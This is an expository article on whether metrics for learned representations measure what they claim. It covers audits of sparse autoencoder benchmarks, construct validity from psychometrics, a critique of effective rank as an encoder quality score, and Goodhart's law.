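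Stricter limits give a fairer test. With a required similarity of 0.95, which allows a component of at most 0.31 in a new direction, the editing score was still 0.68, while the single-latent probing score fell to 0.64. The results support both explanations, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. A high score is weak evidence of meaningful features unless it clearly exceeds such baselines' scores, but the soft-frozen baseline has learned something.

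### Auditing the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six SAEBench evaluations, including *sae-probes*, a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It tested whether each score is stable when only the evaluation's random seed changes, whether it improves during training, and whether it rises with the recovery of known features.

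For the first test, Chanin evaluated the same Gemma Scope autoencoder five times. The last column of the table gives the smallest score difference that is unlikely to be noise when two autoencoders are each evaluated once.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
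| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. On single-latent probing, Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and their best baseline differ by 0.03. That gap would also be within the noise if each had been evaluated only once, but they averaged over three training seeds.

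The second test followed four autoencoders through training on 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Scores for reconstruction, probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL improved. TPP scores improved slightly at the usual setting, which removes 10 latents, but got worse in all four autoencoders when 50 or more were removed. SCR scores at the usual setting got worse in both BatchTopK autoencoders. A researcher who relied on the scores that got worse could conclude that training should stop very early.

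Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four versions: four measures of reconstruction and of how many latents were in use, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL. On nine scores, a different version came first with each seed, fewer than the about 13 expected if the winners were random.

The third test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents, enough for roughly the most common quarter of the features, and measured their true quality with a version of MCC that compares the learned directions with the real ones. Sparse probing scores correlated fairly well with this measure. For concepts built from two or three of the common features, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 when the probe used one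 latent to 0.87 when it used 16. For SCR and TPP, the correlation depended heavily on the number of latents removed.

| Metric | 10 latents removed | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features the dictionary has no room for | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

At its usual setting, TPP was unrelated to quality for the features the autoencoders should have learned. It did better for features they had no room for, so it probably measures some mixing between features. With 500 latents removed, TPP correlated clearly and positively with quality, but on the real language model this was one of the settings where TPP got worse during training. The two tests therefore give conflicting results for TPP when many latents are removed, and the artificial data may lack whatever causes the decline.

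SCR had a respectable correlation of 0.65 at its usual setting. But Chanin built a perfect autoencoder by hand, with exactly the right directions and activations, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. A likely reason is that a perfect dictionary represents a single unwanted feature with one latent. SCR still removes ten, and the other nine may carry information the probe depends on. This would also explain why better autoencoders score worse when the test removes hundreds of latents.

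Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP. This affects the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, which led on five metrics, including these two.

### Why more datasets helped, and what probing misses

Sae-probes was the most reliable metric in the audit, apart from reconstruction. It averages over 113 datasets rather than five and uses cross-validation to set the penalty on large weights in each probe. If the noise in different datasets is independent, the extra datasets should shrink it by a factor of √(113/5), or about 4.8. That would reduce the standard deviation of single-latent probing from 0.009 to about 0.002, close to the 0.001 that Chanin measured. More datasets also make it less likely that a design scores best because it suits one concept.

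The evidence that sae-probes measures the right thing is less direct, because the artificial tasks were a test of sparse probing in general, not of the 113 real datasets. When the probe could use 16 latents, almost all the trained autoencoders scored above 0.99 for single features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so such a test can't show which of two good autoencoders is better.

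Another of Chanin's controls, which shuffles the decoder's directions, shows a larger gap. Each latent still fires on the same texts but has the wrong direction, so the reconstruction is useless. A second control uses random weights throughout, with the number of active latents adjusted to match. All three rows use the same reduced set of tests.

| Autoencoder | Sae-probes, 5 latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR |
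|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so they cannot detect the shuffling. The shuffling may not matter to someone who uses a latent as a detector, but someone who adds the latent's direction to change a model's behaviour would get an unrelated effect. SCR and TPP do detect the shuffling, so they can catch gross faults even though they rank trained autoencoders poorly.

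### Latents that miss examples of their own concept

Automated interpretability can also overlook cases where a latent fails to activate on text that fits its description. If a latent detects words that start with S but misses "short", its description will still predict most of the test texts correctly, because the positive examples are drawn from texts that activate the latent and the random texts used for comparison will rarely contain "short".

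In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure how often this happens. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and ask it to write 10 similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. They don't ask for a description of the latent first, because a vague one could produce texts that shouldn't activate it.

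In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents, sensitivity was only weakly correlated with automated interpretability (0.24). Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were similar, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with texts that had activated it. They rated 79% of these 62 "indistinguishable" from the activating texts, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent.

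Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven designs from SAEBench, including Matryoshka. Absorption is one possible cause, since a larger dictionary has more room for specific latents that can take over from general ones. The figures cover only latents that fire fairly often and still respond when the surrounding text is cut short. These criteria excluded 79% of the latents in the largest autoencoders, so the sensitivity of most of their latents is unknown.

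Sensitivity can also give a high score to a bad latent, since one that fires on every text has a perfect sensitivity of 1. Tian and colleagues use sensitivity in addition to the interpretability score, which such a latent would fail because no description could separate the texts that activate it from those that don't.

### Work since the audit

Researchers still relied on the criticised metrics later in 2026. In August, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) asked in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* whether an autoencoder still works after pruning, which deletes many of the language model's weights so that it needs less compute to run. They argue that reconstruction, absorption, SCR and TPP are "jointly sufficient" to cover the ways the autoencoder could fail.

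Gupte and colleagues compare the same autoencoder before and after pruning, so the audit's results on training don't directly apply, but its results on noise do. They remove ten latents for SCR and TPP, partly because this setting separates the pruning methods most clearly, but TPP scores at this setting are also close to zero and vary widely between seeds. The four metrics also leave out sensitivity. The absorption test checks whether latents for first letters miss some words, but a latent for harmful requests could stop responding to half of them without changing the absorption score.

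The standard scores also don't measure whether a second training run would find the same features. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. In one of its comparisons, an autoencoder with a data budget of 25 million scored 0.812 on automated interpretability and 0.732 on single-latent probing, while a baseline with 500 million scored 0.777 and 0.666. The two also differed in how they selected data and how many latents were active, so the amount of data may not explain the gap. If two runs with equally good scores find different features, each may have found part of a longer list of real ones, or some of the features may be artefacts of training.

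## How to test whether a metric measures what was meant

Chanin could compare sparse autoencoder scores with the true features only because the activations were artificial. Psychologists have long lacked such a comparison, because nobody can directly observe qualities such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such a quality a *construct* and proposed judging a test by whether its scores follow the patterns expected if it measures that construct.

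"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety or academic ambition, and further studies can help separate the two explanations. In the example, the scores correlate with another anxiety scale (0.68) and with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), and patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which is evidence that the test doesn't measure ambition.

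Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two kinds of evidence. A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other methods of measuring the same quality, and *discriminant validity* if it does not agree too closely with measurements of other qualities. Both are necessary because scores partly reflect a test's format. In a 1936 study they re-examined, three subtests of social intelligence correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with a subtest of general mental alertness that used the same kind of task. The scores were therefore no evidence that social intelligence is a separate quality.

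### Questions to ask of a metric

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to machine learning. One of its examples is a model that selects patients for extra care and uses expected costs as its measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. The model therefore underrated Black patients' needs, and more accurate cost forecasts would not have fixed this.

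Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and require several kinds of evidence for it. The table lists these as questions about a representation metric.

| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the same encoder get about the same score on a new sample? |
| Face validity | Do the encoders with the highest and lowest scores look right on inspection? |
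| Content validity | Does the formula cover every part of the property and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do other metrics of the same property rank encoders similarly? |
| Discriminant validity | Is the score unrelated to things that have nothing to do with the property, such as the number of codes? |
| Predictive validity | Does the score predict something outside its own formula, such as accuracy on a later task? |
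| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support what researchers already believe about the property? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people choose or train encoders by the score? |

Evaluations of language models often lack evidence that they measure what was meant. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy rankings resembled those of reasoning benchmarks more than those of other bias benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

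*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators also need to apply the formal models of measurement theory to their results. Researchers who study representations have an advantage over psychologists because they can write down an encoder that has exactly the property they want to measure.

### Eight tests, from cheap to costly

The procedure below starts with tests that need only algebra or hand-written codes, so a metric can fail before anyone trains a network.

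| Test | What a bad result reveals | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the property and the changes that should not matter | A formula that responds to those changes | Whether users need this property |
| 2. Score constructed encoders that clearly have or clearly lack the property | A false positive or false negative | Borderline cases and trained encoders |
| 3. Score random codes and untrained networks of the same size | A score that an encoder can get without learning anything | Whether a score above this baseline comes from the property |
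| 4. Vary the number of codes, the sample size and the correlation between factors, while the property stays fixed | Scores that are not comparable across these conditions | Influences that nobody thought to vary |
| 5. Repeat with new random seeds | Differences too small to interpret | An error that is the same every time |
| 6. Compare with metrics of the same property and of different ones | A metric that measures something else | A fault that the agreeing metrics share |
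| 7. Check whether the score predicts the benefit that people want from the property | A metric that is no use for that purpose | Other purposes, and whether the property causes the benefit |
| 8. Optimise the metric and inspect the result | Ways to raise the score without the property | Tricks that this optimiser did not find |

The second and fourth tests should be used together. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which generates metrics for judging text, tests them for *sensitivity* (scores should fall when quality gets worse) and *stability* (scores should stay the same when quality is unchanged). Neither test is enough by itself, because a metric that always outputs 5 is perfectly stable and a metric that responds to every change is sensitive.

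### Effective rank on hand-written codes

The procedure can be tried on a metric that researchers use to judge encoders without labels. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, start from a table Z with one row of codes for each image. The table's *singular values* σ₁, σ₂, … measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The *effective rank* is, apart from a tiny constant,

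RankMe(Z) = exp( −Σ p_k log p_k ), where p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

If the rows extend equally far along r directions and not at all along the others, every nonzero p_k is 1/r and the score is r. An encoder whose codes all lie along a single direction scores 1.

Garrido and colleagues reason that a linear classifier cannot create new directions, so codes that occupy too few directions limit what it can compute. By this argument, adding directions stops helping once there are more directions than classes.

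People use effective rank to support three claims: that the codes spread evenly over many directions, that one of two runs of the same training method will do better on later tasks, and that an encoder is good in general. Garrido and colleagues make the second claim and warn against using effective rank to compare different methods.

Rotating the codes or multiplying them all by the same number should not affect how evenly they spread, and neither changes their effective rank. But if the codes are meant to support a linear classifier, no invertible linear change should matter. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LiDAR* that a linear map can change the spectrum of the codes arbitrarily. For example, two independent codes with equal spread have an effective rank of 2. Multiplying one by 1,000 lowers the effective rank to 1.01, although a classifier can undo this by dividing a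 weight by 1,000. So a low effective rank does not prove that information is missing.

An encoder that gives every image 100 random numbers scores close to 100 on a large sample. An encoder that sends ten equally common classes to ten perpendicular directions separates them perfectly but scores only 10, or 9 if we first subtract the average code. Both scores measure spread correctly, but as measures of quality the first is a false positive and the second a false negative. These examples are enough to refute the third claim. They don't refute the second, because different runs of one training method are unlikely to include pure noise.

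Random codes usually get a metric's lowest meaningful score, but here they get the highest possible one, so subtracting a chance level would not help. The problem also arises with real data. *Manekko* (2026), a study of encoders for three-dimensional medical scans, reports that every encoder except a random one produces codes with a low effective rank for patches of a scan.

One test is to change conditions that should not affect the score. Using too few images lowers the noise encoder's score, to about 80 with 100 images and about 99 with 1,000. Some researchers divide the score by the number of codes to compare encoders of different widths. If we add 900 codes that are always zero to the ten-class encoder's 100 codes, its score stays at 10 but the divided score falls from 0.10 to 0.01. Correlation between factors also changes the score. The aligned encoder for a dot's position, measured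 from the centre of the square, scores 2 when x and y are independent and equally spread, but 1.62 when their correlation is 0.9. Comparisons are therefore safe only when the encoders are scored on the same images and there are enough of them; Garrido and colleagues used 25,600.

Repeating a metric can show how noisy it is but not that it tracks the right property, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Jacobs and Wallach describe a teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, which is a good reason to distrust the score. The noise encoder gets almost the same effective rank with every seed, but that consistency doesn't show that effective rank measures what was meant.

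*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) groups effective rank with other metrics based on the same singular values. One of these divides the total variance by the largest variance along any direction. Like effective rank, it approaches 100 for the noise encoder and gives 10 for the ten classes, so agreement between the two metrics is weak evidence of quality.

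Another metric in the group is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. It seemed to predict how well a linear classifier would do, but the correlation vanished when Arputharaj and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours instead. They conclude that the ratio had mostly reflected how they fitted the linear classifier.

A correlation with something irrelevant also limits how valid a metric can be. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, if a metric correlates at 0.4 with the number of codes, and the property is unrelated to that number, at least 0.4² = 16% of the reliable variation in the metric is irrelevant to the property.

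### Does effective rank predict later performance?

The original evidence is good for the cases it covers. Garrido and colleagues tested 110 models, trained with five self-supervised methods, on 11 datasets. For three of the methods, VICReg, SimCLR and DINO, they varied one training setting at a time and chose the value that gave the highest effective rank. They computed effective rank on the output of the *projector*, a temporary network like VICReg's expander.

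Choosing with ImageNet labels instead of effective rank would have raised ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average. In tests on the projector's output, choosing without labels lost at most 1.3 points on ImageNet and 3.0 points on the average of the other datasets. In one case, choosing by effective rank gave a result 1.7 points better on the other datasets. But the highest rank did not always give the best result, and a few models with full rank performed badly.

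Thilak and colleagues found that effective rank was a poor guide to accuracy for I-JEPA, a method that learns by predicting the codes of hidden parts of an image. The I-JEPA model chosen by effective rank had an accuracy of 56.8%, while the best available model reached 70.6%. Effective rank rose early in training and then fell, and accuracy peaked at a very different point.

When Thilak and colleagues varied all the settings at random instead of one at a time, the rank correlation between effective rank and accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 for their own metric, LiDAR. One explanation is that random settings produce more failed runs, which are easy to detect. In one of their experiments that varied a single setting, effective rank correlated poorly with accuracy for every model except the worst-performing one.

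LiDAR applies the same entropy formula after comparing how much codes vary between images with how much they vary between altered versions of one image. This discounts variation that does not help to recognise an image. But an encoder could get the maximum score by assigning each image its own random vector and using that vector for all altered versions of the image. Its codes would vary equally in every direction between images and not at all between versions, but they would contain no information about what the images show.

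The results are weaker when researchers compare encoders trained in different ways. Arputharaj and colleagues tested 260 vision models on six datasets and found that the reliability of every label-free metric depended on the architecture and the training objective. The most reliable was *intrinsic dimensionality*, which they estimated from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. They measured the encoder's output because published models rarely include the projector, so they did not test Garrido and colleagues' exact claim. In *Manekko*, the encoder with by far the highest effective rank, 0.83 of the maximum, performed worse than three others. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) also found that encoders ranked differently by effective rank than by accuracy at detecting disease.

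Training settings can affect both rank and performance. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and measured the effective rank of the weights that turn the final representation into a score for each possible next word. Models with a higher rank tended to predict text better, but some models of the same size with nearly equal losses had ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Processing more examples in each training step consistently raised the rank, while performance first improved and then got worse. This evidence is indirect because weights are not a representation, but the final-layer representations did not reliably predict performance either.

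The effect of a higher rank can depend on the task. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) analyses a linear predictor with a fixed penalty on large weights. Rescaling two independent codes from variances of 1.8 and 0.2 to variances of 1.2 and 0.8 raises the effective rank, which the paper computes from variances, from 1.38 to 1.96. The rescaling does not change the information in the codes. But with a penalty of 1, the error in predicting the quantity behind the second code falls from 69% to 31% of that quantity's variance, while the error for the first code rises from 13% to 21%.

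In trained models, a metric's usefulness also depends on what one wants to predict. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examined when a system for African languages should spend more computation on an input. Effective rank was weakly related to how much the extra computation changed a probability (a correlation of −0.13), but not to whether it changed the prediction.

Effective rank is therefore a valid measure of how evenly codes spread over directions, and a sharp fall in it is a useful warning of collapse. Fair evidence also supports using it to choose between runs of VICReg, SimCLR or DINO when labels are unavailable. Effective rank is not valid for ranking encoders trained by different methods, and a high score is not evidence that an encoder is useful.

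### What happens when people optimise it

A metric can predict performance among existing models and stop doing so once people select or train models to score well on it. This is often called Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways it can happen, all of which could affect effective rank:

- *Regressional.* The run with the highest score is usually lucky as well as good. If usefulness and unrelated noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, and both follow a bell curve, a run that scores 10 above average owes only about 5 of this to usefulness.
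- *Extremal.* A relationship that holds for ordinary scores can break down at extreme ones. Garrido and colleagues' badly performing models with full rank are an example.
- *Causal.* Someone can raise the score without affecting what made it a good sign. Making the codes uncorrelated and giving them equal variance maximises effective rank but adds no information.
- *Adversarial.* Other people may exploit the metric for their own ends. If buyers compared encoders by effective rank, a seller could rescale the codes before release.

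Training an encoder only to maximise effective rank would quickly expose the metric's main fault, which is that random codes already score close to the maximum. VICReg also rewards an even, uncorrelated spread of codes, but only alongside its invariance term. A quantity can therefore be useful as one term in an objective even if it is useless on its own. Thilak and colleagues point out that self-supervised objectives often encourage such a spread, so a high effective rank may show only that training produced it.

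The result also depends on how far the optimisation goes and where it starts. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, the true value of a situation is x + y, where neither quantity can be negative and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. Someone who measures only x and maximises it reaches an x of about 4.25 and a y of 0. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, worth 6 in total, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. A researcher who optimises a metric should therefore inspect the encoder at several stages and compare each version with the starting one.

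### Can anyone validate a metric for a property without a definition?

Researchers do not agree on what words such as "disentangled" and "good" mean, so this testing may seem pointless for those properties. Cronbach and Meehl accept part of this objection. They write that without a largely shared account of the construct, "public validation is impossible". Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others, and another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not.

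Measurement can begin with a vague concept. People could feel that some objects were hotter than others long before they had a theory of heat. The height of a mercury column roughly matched what they felt, and different observers got the same readings. The readings also revealed regularities that touch could not, such as stable melting points. A theory later explained why mercury expands, and people now trust a thermometer more than their hands.

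Researchers can test a metric on cases that everyone would judge the same way. However people define a good representation for telling ten classes apart, they will prefer one that separates the classes perfectly to one made of random numbers. Effective rank is higher for the random numbers, so researchers can reject it as a measure of quality without first agreeing on a definition. Bean and colleagues similarly advise benchmark designers who lack an agreed definition to say what a phenomenon is not, for instance that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

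Researchers can use clear cases to rule out a bad metric, but not to choose between metrics that differ only on disputed cases, such as the rotated code for a dot's position. For disputed cases, Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which meaning they are measuring. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a similar framework by Wallach and colleagues, in which researchers turn a broad concept into a precise one before they design the measurement. Anyone who uses the term with a different meaning will have to validate the metric again for that meaning.
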